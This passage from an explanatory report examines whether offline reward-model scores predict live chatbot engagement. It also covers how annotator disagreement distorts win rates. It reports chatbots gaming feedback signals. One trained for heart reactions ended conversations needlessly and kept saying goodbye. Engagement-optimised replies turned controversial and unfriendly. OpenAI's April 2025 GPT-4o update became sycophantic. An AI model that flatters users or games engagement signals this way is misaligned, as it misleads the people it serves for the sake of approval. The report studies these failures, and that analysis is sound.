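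The paper describes the five as a mix of model-based judges and rule-based checkers, and doesn't identify any of them as a preference reward model or a pairwise judge. But A and B reported net win rates (wins minus losses), which implies that responses were being compared. They are the audit's closest test of whether win rates predict engagement, and they did badly. The published percentages imply that 122 of the 157 contrasts showed a clear change online and that evaluator A made 135 calls, 60 of them correct. Only 35 contrasts were unresolved, so at least 40 of A's other 75 calls must have been in the wrong direction. On clear changes, A therefore got the direction right at most 60% of the time, not much better than chance.

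This comparison favours the calibrated score, which had been fitted to past A/B results and could use the tier label. The rivals may have been built to check quality or safety rather than to predict engagement. Li and colleagues also had to use text-recognition software to read A's and B's figures from screenshots. The raw classifier, which wasn't calibrated, led A by only 8.3 points, with a range from −2.3 to 11.2 when they resampled experiments. So the audit doesn't settle whether predicting behaviour works better than comparing responses.

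### Testing more than one reply

Most offline scores are based on a single reply, while an A/B test measures whole conversations. Li and colleagues tried to make offline scores reflect later turns by having a language model play the user for several more turns. On 1,000 selected conversations, three simulated turns raised F1 from 68.2% to 81.9%, but eight turns lowered it to 76.2%. Simulating three turns in 250 conversations gave an F1 of 79.8%, higher than scoring one reply in each of 5,000 conversations.

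The best settings were chosen on the same 130 contrasts used to measure the gain. On a broader set of 218, the gain shrank to 6.6 points and could have been zero. On the 90 contrasts where the raw score had performed very poorly, its F1 stayed below 5% even with simulated turns.

Picking informative conversations helped most when the suite was small. A suite of 100 selected conversations reached 66.3%, compared with 32.4% for 100 random ones. The advantage fell to 3 points at 1,000 conversations and was 7 points at 2,000.

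All the offline predictions predate the experiments they're compared with, so they couldn't have been tuned to the results. However, Li and colleagues assembled the results after the outcomes were known, and hadn't chosen the analysis or the split by tier in advance. They also warn that engagement isn't the same as users' welfare.

### Predicting hearts

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used a label that users give deliberately, the heart that Meta AI users can add to a chatbot message by pressing and holding it. Meta calls this a Love reaction, and about one message in 1,000 gets one. The researchers trained a pointwise model, P[Love], on a million replies to predict whether a reply would receive a heart. They then tested it on later conversations, using random pairs of one reply with a heart and one without. The model scored the reply with the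 heart higher in about 85% of pairs.

Han and colleagues then averaged P[Love] over the replies of ten chatbot versions, none of them trained to earn hearts, to the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' averages had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in how often users gave hearts in A/B tests. With ten versions, the 95% interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, so the relationship was clearly strong. Hearts were also unusually easy to predict this way, because P[Love] predicts the same act that the tests count. They report similar success with several other signals, but say that long-term signals such as retention are much harder to model.

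Next they trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in the weight given to P[Love], which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, alongside fixed weights for helpfulness and safety. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the moderate weight raised the rate of heart reactions by 9.7% (95% interval roughly 1% to 19%) and the stronger one raised it by 28% (19% to 37%). These intervals are somewhat too narrow because they were calculated as if prompts from the same user were independent. The average P[Love] score had risen by 18% and 33%, so training against the score hadn't made it noticeably worse at predicting heart reactions.

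But the chatbot also said goodbye more often, with the share of replies containing "bye" rising from 0.72% to 2.0% under the moderate weight and 2.8% under the stronger one. Users often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. Under the stronger weight, the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and it kept saying goodbye to a user who repeatedly sent gibberish.

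More frequent use of "bye" explains little of the 28% gain. If a reply with "bye" is twice as likely to get a heart, raising the share of such replies from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase the rate of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the gain probably came from a warmer tone, and the gain was largest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. But average helpfulness, as scored by another reward model, fell by 4% under the moderate weight and 16% under the stronger one.

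In Li and colleagues' terms, the label failed. P[Love] predicted hearts correctly, but an A/B test that counted only hearts would have picked the version that ended conversations needlessly. Han and colleagues had chosen hearts partly because they correlated with retention. When hearts' share of a user's first-day feedback was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher. That doesn't show that causing more hearts makes people stay, since people who like the chatbot may both give more hearts and stay longer. The paper gives no retention results for the trained versions.

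P[Love] is pointwise because its labels come from ordinary use, where a user normally sees one reply and there's no rejected reply to compare it with. To measure how much accuracy is lost by training without pairs, Han and colleagues kept one reply from each pair in a public dataset of paired comparisons and trained a reward model on those replies. Its accuracy on new pairs was only about 3% lower than that of a model trained on complete pairs, and the gap shrank with more data.

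### Chai and the choice of label

An earlier experiment shows how much the label can matter over a longer period. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) ran the experiment on a Chai Research app where people chat with fictional characters, much like Meta's. The chatbot wrote four candidate replies, and a pointwise reward model chose the one the user saw. For 30 days, the researchers compared three such reward models with no reward model, assigning a separate group of new users to each of the four setups.

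| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% (±4.4) |
| The user doesn't ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% (±4.5) |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% (±4.5) |

The model that lengthened conversations the most improved retention the least. This is a problem for Chai's usual procedure, which first tested a reward model for about 12 hours and ran the longer retention test only if the model beat the previous best on conversation length. A model that raised length by 3.6% would probably not have reached the retention test.

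Users' star ratings were a weaker label. About 84% of ratings were the maximum of four stars, and a reward model that predicted four stars had no clear effect on conversation length (+1.2%, ±2.5). One that predicted at least three stars lengthened conversations by 9.8%, which suggests that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding excellent ones. Irvine and colleagues also found that an artificial delay of one second shortened conversations by 3%, an effect that no score based on text can predict.

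Their manuscript is unfinished, with placeholders where some figures should be. It also addresses a slightly different question from Li and colleagues' audit. It shows that choosing replies with a reward model changed users' behaviour, but not whether a higher offline score would have predicted a larger change.

### Nextdoor's two reward models

Nextdoor's experiment with email subject lines is unusual because Zeng and colleagues trained pointwise and pairwise models on the same users' behaviour. For each post, they randomly split users into two groups, used a subject line written by ChatGPT for one group and the post's opening words for the other, and compared click rates. They kept posts with at least 300 emails and a difference in click rate of more than 10%, which left about 50,000 examples.

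The best pointwise model predicted the winning line 66.85% of the time and the best pairwise model 64.98%. Pairwise models usually do better, but the gap here is small and the paper doesn't report its uncertainty. An untrained GPT-3.5 predicted the winning line 42.5% of the time.

The pointwise model was wrong a third of the time but still improved results in the live test. Without the model, ChatGPT's subject lines reduced sessions by 6.5% compared with the posts' opening words. Telling ChatGPT to extract a phrase from the post reduced the loss to 2.8%. When the pointwise model chose between the extracted phrase and the opening words, sessions rose by 1%.

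Choosing the best of five ChatGPT lines instead of using a single one raised the average offline reward score by 42%, but in a live test, choosing from more than two candidates worked no better than choosing between two. Zeng and colleagues suggest that noise from a technical difference in that test may explain this result.

They also fine-tuned a generator whose lines scored at least as high as the opening words 84% of the time, compared with 45% for ChatGPT's lines. This win rate counted ties as wins, and most of the generator's lines were identical to the opening words. The generator's average score was only 0.4% higher than ChatGPT's. Zeng and colleagues noticed this and left the generator out of their A/B tests.

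### Quality scores and expert judges

Two more recent studies used offline scores that measured quality instead of user behaviour. *Quality Over Clicks* (Sun, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) examined the suggested questions in an Alibaba shopping assistant, where clicks were too scarce to train a model. An LLM judge checked whether each suggestion was answerable, factually sound and informative. Across three live groups, those with higher quality scores had more chat activity. The final version increased the main measure of chat activity by 6.81% over a version with ordinary reinforcement learning, and orders rose by 8.47%. The researchers call the correlation between offline and online results strong, but three groups would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six.

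Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, used human judges as a check between offline scoring and an A/B test of an AI search tool at RedNote, a Chinese social network. They calibrated a set of rules and LLM judges against experts, then trained a model on the resulting scores. In blind comparisons with other versions on 1,000 queries, experts preferred the new model's answers more often. In an A/B test with 10% of traffic in each group, the share of answers that users properly read rose by 1.03% and repeat searches fell by 2.81%. The offline scores, expert preferences and A/B results all favored the new model, but this evidence comes from only one launch.

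RedNote treats another search as a sign that the answer fell short, while Li and colleagues' classifier treats a new session within six hours as success. Each choice is reasonable for its product, but a score trained for one product could be badly wrong for the other.

### Blind comparisons on live traffic

A developer can also measure a win rate during a release. While gradually rolling out Grok 4.1 between 1 and 14 November 2025, xAI ran "continuous blind pairwise evaluations on live traffic" and reported that the new model beat its predecessor in 64.78% of them. In *Grok 4.1 Now Available to All Users*, TechRepublic interpreted this to mean that users judged the responses, but xAI's phrase could also mean that annotators or a model judged responses to users' prompts.

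If users did judge, the figure has advantages over a reward-model win rate. The people who wrote the prompts know what they wanted, reward-model errors can't distort their votes, and the prompts come from current use instead of a fixed suite. A human win rate near 65% would be a very large improvement, since Meta's annotators never gave a version a win rate above 52.5% against its predecessor.

The comparison would still measure which of two replies people choose, not whether they use the product more. Interpreting it also depends on the number of votes, how xAI treated ties and how it selected voters, since people who stop to compare two replies may not be typical users. Such a comparison is most useful alongside an A/B test of the same release, and Meta did not have both for version 12.

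### How far the studies agree

| Study | What the offline score predicts or judges | What the live test measured | Live evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | A new session within six hours | Engagement over seven days | 27 experiments |
| Han and colleagues | A heart on the reply | Heart rate | 10 versions, then 2 trained for hearts |
| Irvine and colleagues | Continuing, or not asking for another reply | Conversation length and 30-day retention | 3 reward models in the main test |
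| Zeng and colleagues | Which subject line gets more clicks | Sessions | One product |
| Sun and colleagues (Alibaba) | Quality of suggested questions | Chat activity and orders | 3 groups |
| Wu and colleagues | Quality of search answers | Reading and repeat searches | One launch |

Offline scores agreed most closely with live tests when both measured the same user action, as with hearts. They were less reliable for predicting broader or later outcomes, and at Chai the two measures of success ranked the reward models differently. No test lasted longer than 30 days. None compared pointwise and pairwise preference models against A/B results across many releases, so Meta's short record with its character chatbot remains the most direct evidence on reward-model win rates.

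All of these results come from companies testing their own products. Li and colleagues withhold their weights, and Han and colleagues removed the numbers from the plot behind their correlation of 0.95, so outsiders can't check either calculation. Chai did release its conversation data. Companies also have more reason to publish a score that worked than one that failed, so Meta's account of version 12 is valuable.

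Candidates that score badly offline usually never reach an A/B test, so their effect on users would stay unknown even if companies published everything. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their audit covers only completed experiments, so they can't tell how many good candidates a score would reject.

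## Studies of annotators and users

A reward model predicts the choices of the people who labelled its training data. Those people often disagree, and their answers depend on how the question is asked. User signals such as a thumbs-up come from the people whose preferences developers want to measure, but these signals have their own biases.

### How often annotators disagree, and about what

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of responses, mostly to requests from real users. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the two responses directly. In HelpSteer2, three to five annotators scored each response from 1 to 5, and the researchers treated the higher score as a preference. They counted a pair as divided if annotators preferred different responses and at least one of them felt strongly. By this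 measure, annotators were divided on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator thought the first response was significantly better and at least one other thought the second was.

The researchers then read samples of the pairs that divided annotators and noted likely causes, often more than one per pair. Length was the most common, noted in 38% of the sampled pairs from MultiPref and 44% from HelpSteer2. For example, one prompt asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers ran to 356 and 53 words. Formatting and ambiguous prompts were each noted in at least 20% of the pairs in both datasets. Errors in a response, which some annotators may have missed or minded less, were noted in 14% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs.

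Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects differences in taste, not annotators' mistakes. That is plausible, but their method can't fully establish it. The responses don't show whether an annotator clicked carelessly, so a reader looking for the cause of a disagreement will probably attribute it to whatever difference the responses happen to have. Three of the researchers also labelled the same 100 new pairs, and they agreed only moderately on the causes of disagreement.

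### How a 60:40 split becomes a 100% win rate

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer warm replies and 40% prefer brisk ones, whatever the prompt. A developer compares a new, warm version of a chatbot with an old, brisk one that gives the same advice. A pointwise model that learns these preferences exactly scores the warm reply $\log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$ higher on every prompt, so the new version has a reward-model win rate of 100% but a human win rate of 60%.

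Averaging the predicted probabilities gives the correct 60%, but only if the reward model learned from individual labels. Developers often reduce several labels to a majority vote first. With three annotators per pair, the share of pairs on which the majority picks the warm reply is

$$0.6^3 + 3(0.6^2)(0.4) = 0.648$$

With five annotators, the chance that a majority prefers the warm style is 68%. A reward model trained on majority votes therefore overestimates support for that style, even when the developer averages the model's probabilities.

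The win rate is also very sensitive when annotators are almost evenly split. If support for the warm style falls from 52% to 48% on every prompt, its win rate falls from 100% to 0%. Real win rates change less abruptly because opinion varies from prompt to prompt, but a small difference in taste between two groups of annotators could still produce a large difference between the win rates of reward models trained on their choices. If Meta did use separate reward models for internal and user traffic, this may have contributed to the disagreement over version 12.

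Training can make a chatbot use the majority's preferred style almost all the time, even when the majority is small. If a chatbot starts out using each style half the time, the earlier formula for the ideal result of training puts the odds of a warm reply at $1.5^{1/\beta}$, where a smaller $\beta$ means stronger training. The chatbot is then warm 60% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 88% at $\beta = 0.2$, and 98% at $\beta = 0.1$. With strong training, the 40% of people who prefer the other style almost never get it. If the product's users have the opposite tastes from its annotators, most users almost never get the style they prefer.

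### Reward models on divided pairs

Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models don't reliably give two responses similar scores when annotators are divided over which is better. They trained one model to predict HelpSteer2's five-point scores. Its scores for the two responses differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 when they strongly disagreed, and 0.86 when most called a tie.

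They also tested whether the size of the gap could distinguish pairs on which annotators strongly disagreed from pairs on which they agreed. For their Bradley–Terry models, it did slightly worse than guessing, even when the models were trained on every annotator's label.

Their alternative gives each response a mean score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$, which represents how much annotators differ about it. During training, the difference between two scores follows the normal distribution

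$$r_A - r_B \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\mu_A-\mu_B,\; \sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2-2\rho\,\sigma_A\sigma_B\big)$$

where $\rho$ is higher when more annotators call the pair a tie. A difference between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as a tie, and one beyond 1.5 in either direction counts as a strong preference.

A single score per response can't distinguish pairs between which annotators see little difference from pairs on which they strongly disagree. For example, two pairs might both have a mean difference of 0.4 in favour of A. If the standard deviation of the difference is 0.5, the model predicts that 54% of annotators will call a tie and about 1% will strongly prefer A. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts that 36% will strongly prefer A and 26% will strongly prefer B.

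Both the new model and the Bradley–Terry model trained on majority votes predicted individual choices with 66% accuracy. Given one pair from MultiPref on which annotators were strongly divided and one on which they agreed, the new model identified the divided pair 62% of the time, compared with 46% for the Bradley–Terry model. Despite this improvement, a developer who used the new model to filter out divisive prompts would still make many mistakes.

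LLM judges also tend to pick a winner whether or not annotators agree. On MultiPref, one judge picked a winner on 73% of the pairs where annotators agreed and 74% of those where they were divided. When annotators were divided over whether a chatbot should comply with a request or refuse it, the judge preferred the complying response 68% of the time and the refusal 18%. A version that refuses more often may therefore lose many comparisons in which people disagree about whether it should have refused.

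Zhang and colleagues recommend leaving divisive prompts out of general benchmarks, and Meta's accuracy tests on unanimous pairs also exclude such disagreements. Reporting win rates on divisive prompts separately would be more useful, since they show which users a new version pleases at the expense of others.

### When dissent counts as incompetence

Other researchers treat disagreement mainly as a sign of unreliable annotators. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each response one true reward and each worker $s$ a competence $\beta_s$ between −1 and 1. (This is a different quantity from the $\beta$ used in training.) The probability that the worker prefers response $w$ to response $l$ is

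$$P(w \succ l \mid s) = \sigma\big(\beta_s(r_w-r_l)\big)$$

A competence of 1 describes an ideal annotator, 0 describes someone who clicks at random, and −1 describes an adversary who picks the worse response. The algorithm estimates the rewards and the competences together, without needing questions with known answers. It reportedly works well even when many workers are spammers.

This is sensible if dissenters are clicking at random. In the 60:40 example, however, each annotator consistently prefers one style, so the model fits the labels best by giving the 60% a competence near 1 and the 40% a competence near −1. It then treats every vote for a brisk reply as an adversary's vote, and so as further evidence that warm replies are better. The 60:40 split becomes near-unanimity among the workers the model rates as competent.

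The labels alone can't determine which group is competent, because reversing the sign of every reward and every competence leaves all the probabilities unchanged. Identifying the competent group requires something more, such as an assumption that most workers are reliable.

When an annotator disagrees with the majority, developers can look for evidence of carelessness by showing them some of the same pairs again. Someone who clicks at random will often contradict their earlier choices, while someone with unusual tastes will usually repeat them. Developers can also include a few pairs in which one reply has an obvious factual error, since even a person who prefers brisk replies should reject a wrong one.

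### Rating one response or choosing between two

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, compared ratings of single responses on a seven-point scale with direct choices between the same responses. They converted the ratings into choices by counting the higher-rated response as the preferred one. People judged 500 pairs both ways, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged about 42,000.

| Ratings compared with direct choices | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
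|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| A tie one way, a winner the other | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Bansal and colleagues report that people's ratings of responses were inconsistent with their choices between them in about 60% of comparisons, but most of the mismatches involved a tie. When neither method produced a tie, the ratings and choices agreed about two-thirds of the time.

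Much of the remaining mismatch could be ordinary disagreement between people. The researchers also found that one annotator's choices matched the majority of three others 62.7% of the time, counting cases where only one side called a tie as half a match. By the same rule, ratings and direct choices matched 63.1% of the time, so switching between the two methods changed the verdict about as much as switching annotators. Both figures are low, since unrelated answers with the same proportions of ties and wins would score about 56% in the comparison of ratings with choices.

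Ratings and pairwise choices can disagree even when they come from the same judge. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave both and was about as inconsistent as people were. Its ratings tied on 57% of pairs, largely because it gave most responses a 5 or a 6.

Whether evaluators are asked for ratings or choices has a clearer effect on win rates, where random disagreements should mostly cancel out. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its direct choices, then had each model pick the best of 64 responses to each of 553 instructions. When people compared the picked responses with those of an older OpenAI model, the win rate was 39.2% for the model trained on ratings and 45.1% for the one trained on choices. Randomly picked responses won 33.9%. When people rated each response alone, the model trained on ratings gained 5.0 points over random picking and the one trained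 on choices gained 4.3, so the advantage of training on choices disappeared. Each win rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive.

Annotators' pairwise choices and separate ratings may disagree partly because the two tasks draw attention to different qualities. For one pair of responses, annotators choosing between them preferred the denser one and found the other dull. Annotators rating them separately marked the denser one down, partly for not following the instructions.

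*Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (Smith, Hsu and colleagues, 2022) found a similar effect in live chat. The study compared BlenderBot, a Facebook chatbot, with three variants. Some crowdworkers chose between two replies at every turn or between two finished conversations, while others talked to one chatbot, rating each reply and then the whole conversation. The table gives BlenderBot's win rate for overall preference.

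| BlenderBot's opponent | Choosing replies | Choosing conversations | Rating replies | Rating conversations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, shorter replies | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Much smaller model | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Same size, no dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

The researchers suggest that people notice differences in length more when they see both chatbots' replies together. Users normally see one reply at a time, so the ratings may better reflect how much length matters in ordinary use. But those figures are rough because each chatbot received only about 68 whole-conversation ratings. The win rate also depends on how wins are counted, since BlenderBot won more turns in 93% of conversations but won 82% of individual turns.

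Differences between judges can explain many of the mismatches between ratings and choices on individual pairs. The question judges are asked can also shift a whole win rate when two chatbot versions differ in something visible, such as length.

Meta's pointwise model was trained on the same comparisons as the pairwise one, so both may give too much weight to differences that people notice only when they see responses side by side. These findings therefore don't establish that the pointwise model predicts people's ratings.

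### Why user signals mislead

Users' own reactions are a limited measure of preference, even though they seem to avoid the problem of whose preference a reward model predicts. Users react only when they choose to, and the timing of a reaction affects what a model learns from it.

Nie and colleagues found that Meta's users often gave no thumbs-up when a character asked a clarifying question, then gave one to the concrete answer that followed. A model trained on these reactions learned to favour long answers over clarifying questions, even where the question had made the answer possible. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when characters were thanking them or wishing them good night. For much the same reason, Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions produced a chatbot that said goodbye too often.

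Another bias came from the mix of tasks. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between tasks such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model could predict reactions by recognising the task. If 90% of reactions to image requests and 60% of reactions to role-play are positive, and each task has the same number of reactions, a model that scores only the task and ignores the reply will rate a random positive example above a random negative one 70% of the time, counting ties as half. This model would be useless for computing a win rate, because both replies answer the same prompt and would get the same score.

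An accuracy test for a user-signal model should therefore compare replies within the same task, and preferably in similar conversations. Nie and colleagues also found that their models relied too heavily on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns. A test on random pairs from different conversations, like the one used for the "Love" model, can't rule out this kind of shortcut.

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, looked for feedback in the conversations themselves. They used 3.1 million BlenderBot messages from the public to train classifiers that predicted different features of the user's next message. For each classifier, the chatbot wrote 20 candidate replies and sent the one the classifier scored highest. Crowdworkers compared these replies with BlenderBot's usual ones, and an LLM judge checked them for unwelcome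 behaviour.

| Signal used to pick the reply | Wins minus losses | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual reply) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| User replies at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| User writes at least 5 joyful words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Picking replies that users were likely to answer didn't make people prefer them, and it made the chatbot more controversial and unfriendly. Pang and colleagues suggest that controversial or unfriendly replies may provoke users into answering. People did prefer replies picked because they were likely to draw long messages from users, though a long message can also be a tirade. The joyful signal did well on every measure in the researchers' table, but they warn that avoiding controversy could also discourage conversations about injustice or personal trouble.

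The new chatbots weren't released, so the study couldn't measure whether users would have replied more often. But it found that optimizing a chatbot for a plausible sign of engagement can produce replies that people like less.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o was sycophantic even though offline evaluations and early user reactions were both favourable. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as a reward in reinforcement learning.

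OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favour agreeable responses. Although each change had looked beneficial by itself, the company believes that together they weakened the main reward that had been keeping sycophancy in check.

A hypothetical example shows how several changes can together make training favour flattery when none would do so alone. Suppose the main reward scores a flattering reply 0.5 points below a candid one, and three separate changes each add 0.2 points to the flattering reply. Training still favours the candid reply after any one or two of the changes, but all three together put the flattering reply 0.1 points ahead. Testing each change alone would not reveal the problem. OpenAI's explanation is an early assessment, and the company published no experiment that isolates the effect of the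 thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

The company's A/B tests typically measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. The company did not publish separate results for this update. Switching from pointwise to pairwise judgement might not have helped, because someone can enjoy a flattering reply whether they see it alone or next to another.

Before launch, the offline evaluations included no specific test for sycophancy. The expert testers didn't explicitly identify it, though some worried about the change in tone and style.

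The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night to reduce it. On Monday the company began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing and let volunteers try some models early. Using LLM judges in the sycophancy tests would require care, since they favoured agreement more than people did in the controlled experiments.

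OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode, attributes it to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Win rates and thumbs-up ratings reflect what people like when they read a reply. They can't include consequences that haven't happened yet but would affect a considered preference, such as whether the business idea the chatbot praised loses money or whether the praise still feels sincere after a month.

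The company also said that a single default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. Letting people choose a personality could help with differences in taste, such as the 60:40 split. It would help less with sycophancy, because some people would choose a flattering one.

### Whether engagement reveals what people want

There are good reasons to trust engagement over annotators' judgments. Smith and colleagues point out that crowdworkers and experts may not be a chatbot's intended audience, while people who choose to talk to it without pay have genuine interests. Users also give up their own time to chat, whereas picking a reply in an annotation task takes almost no effort. And people are poor at stating which features of a response they reward, so asking them is not clearly better than measuring engagement.

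Repeated use is stronger evidence of user preference than a single click, because a person who returns after a month has had time to discover bad advice or tire of flattery. If a new version raises retention in a randomised test, it is fair to infer that more people found it worth using, at least by their own standards at the time.

The main objection to engagement as a measure of preference is that people can keep using something for reasons they wouldn't endorse. A provocative reply can prolong a conversation by annoying the user, and a failed answer can bring the user back to try again. Flattery can keep people coming back because it prevents them from noticing a mistake. In Anthropic's study of Claude conversations, users who had adopted false beliefs still tended to give a thumbs-up. Measuring engagement over a longer period doesn't correct the problem if users never learn what went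 wrong.

High engagement is better evidence of users' considered preferences when they can see how the chatbot affects their lives and could easily stop using it. Users usually find out quickly whether a recipe or a piece of code worked. When they use a chatbot for companionship or relationship advice, they may never know what a more candid chatbot would have led them to do, so their engagement is weaker evidence of what they would prefer on reflection.

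None of the engagement experiments described here measured well-being, so they can't show whether the versions people used more also left them better off. A developer could find out more by randomly assigning people to one of two versions for several weeks, then asking about their mood, their relationships and any decisions they regret. The developer could also let them try the other version and ask which they would keep. Those answers would still be self-reports, and someone who had come to depend on a flattering chatbot might well choose to keep it.
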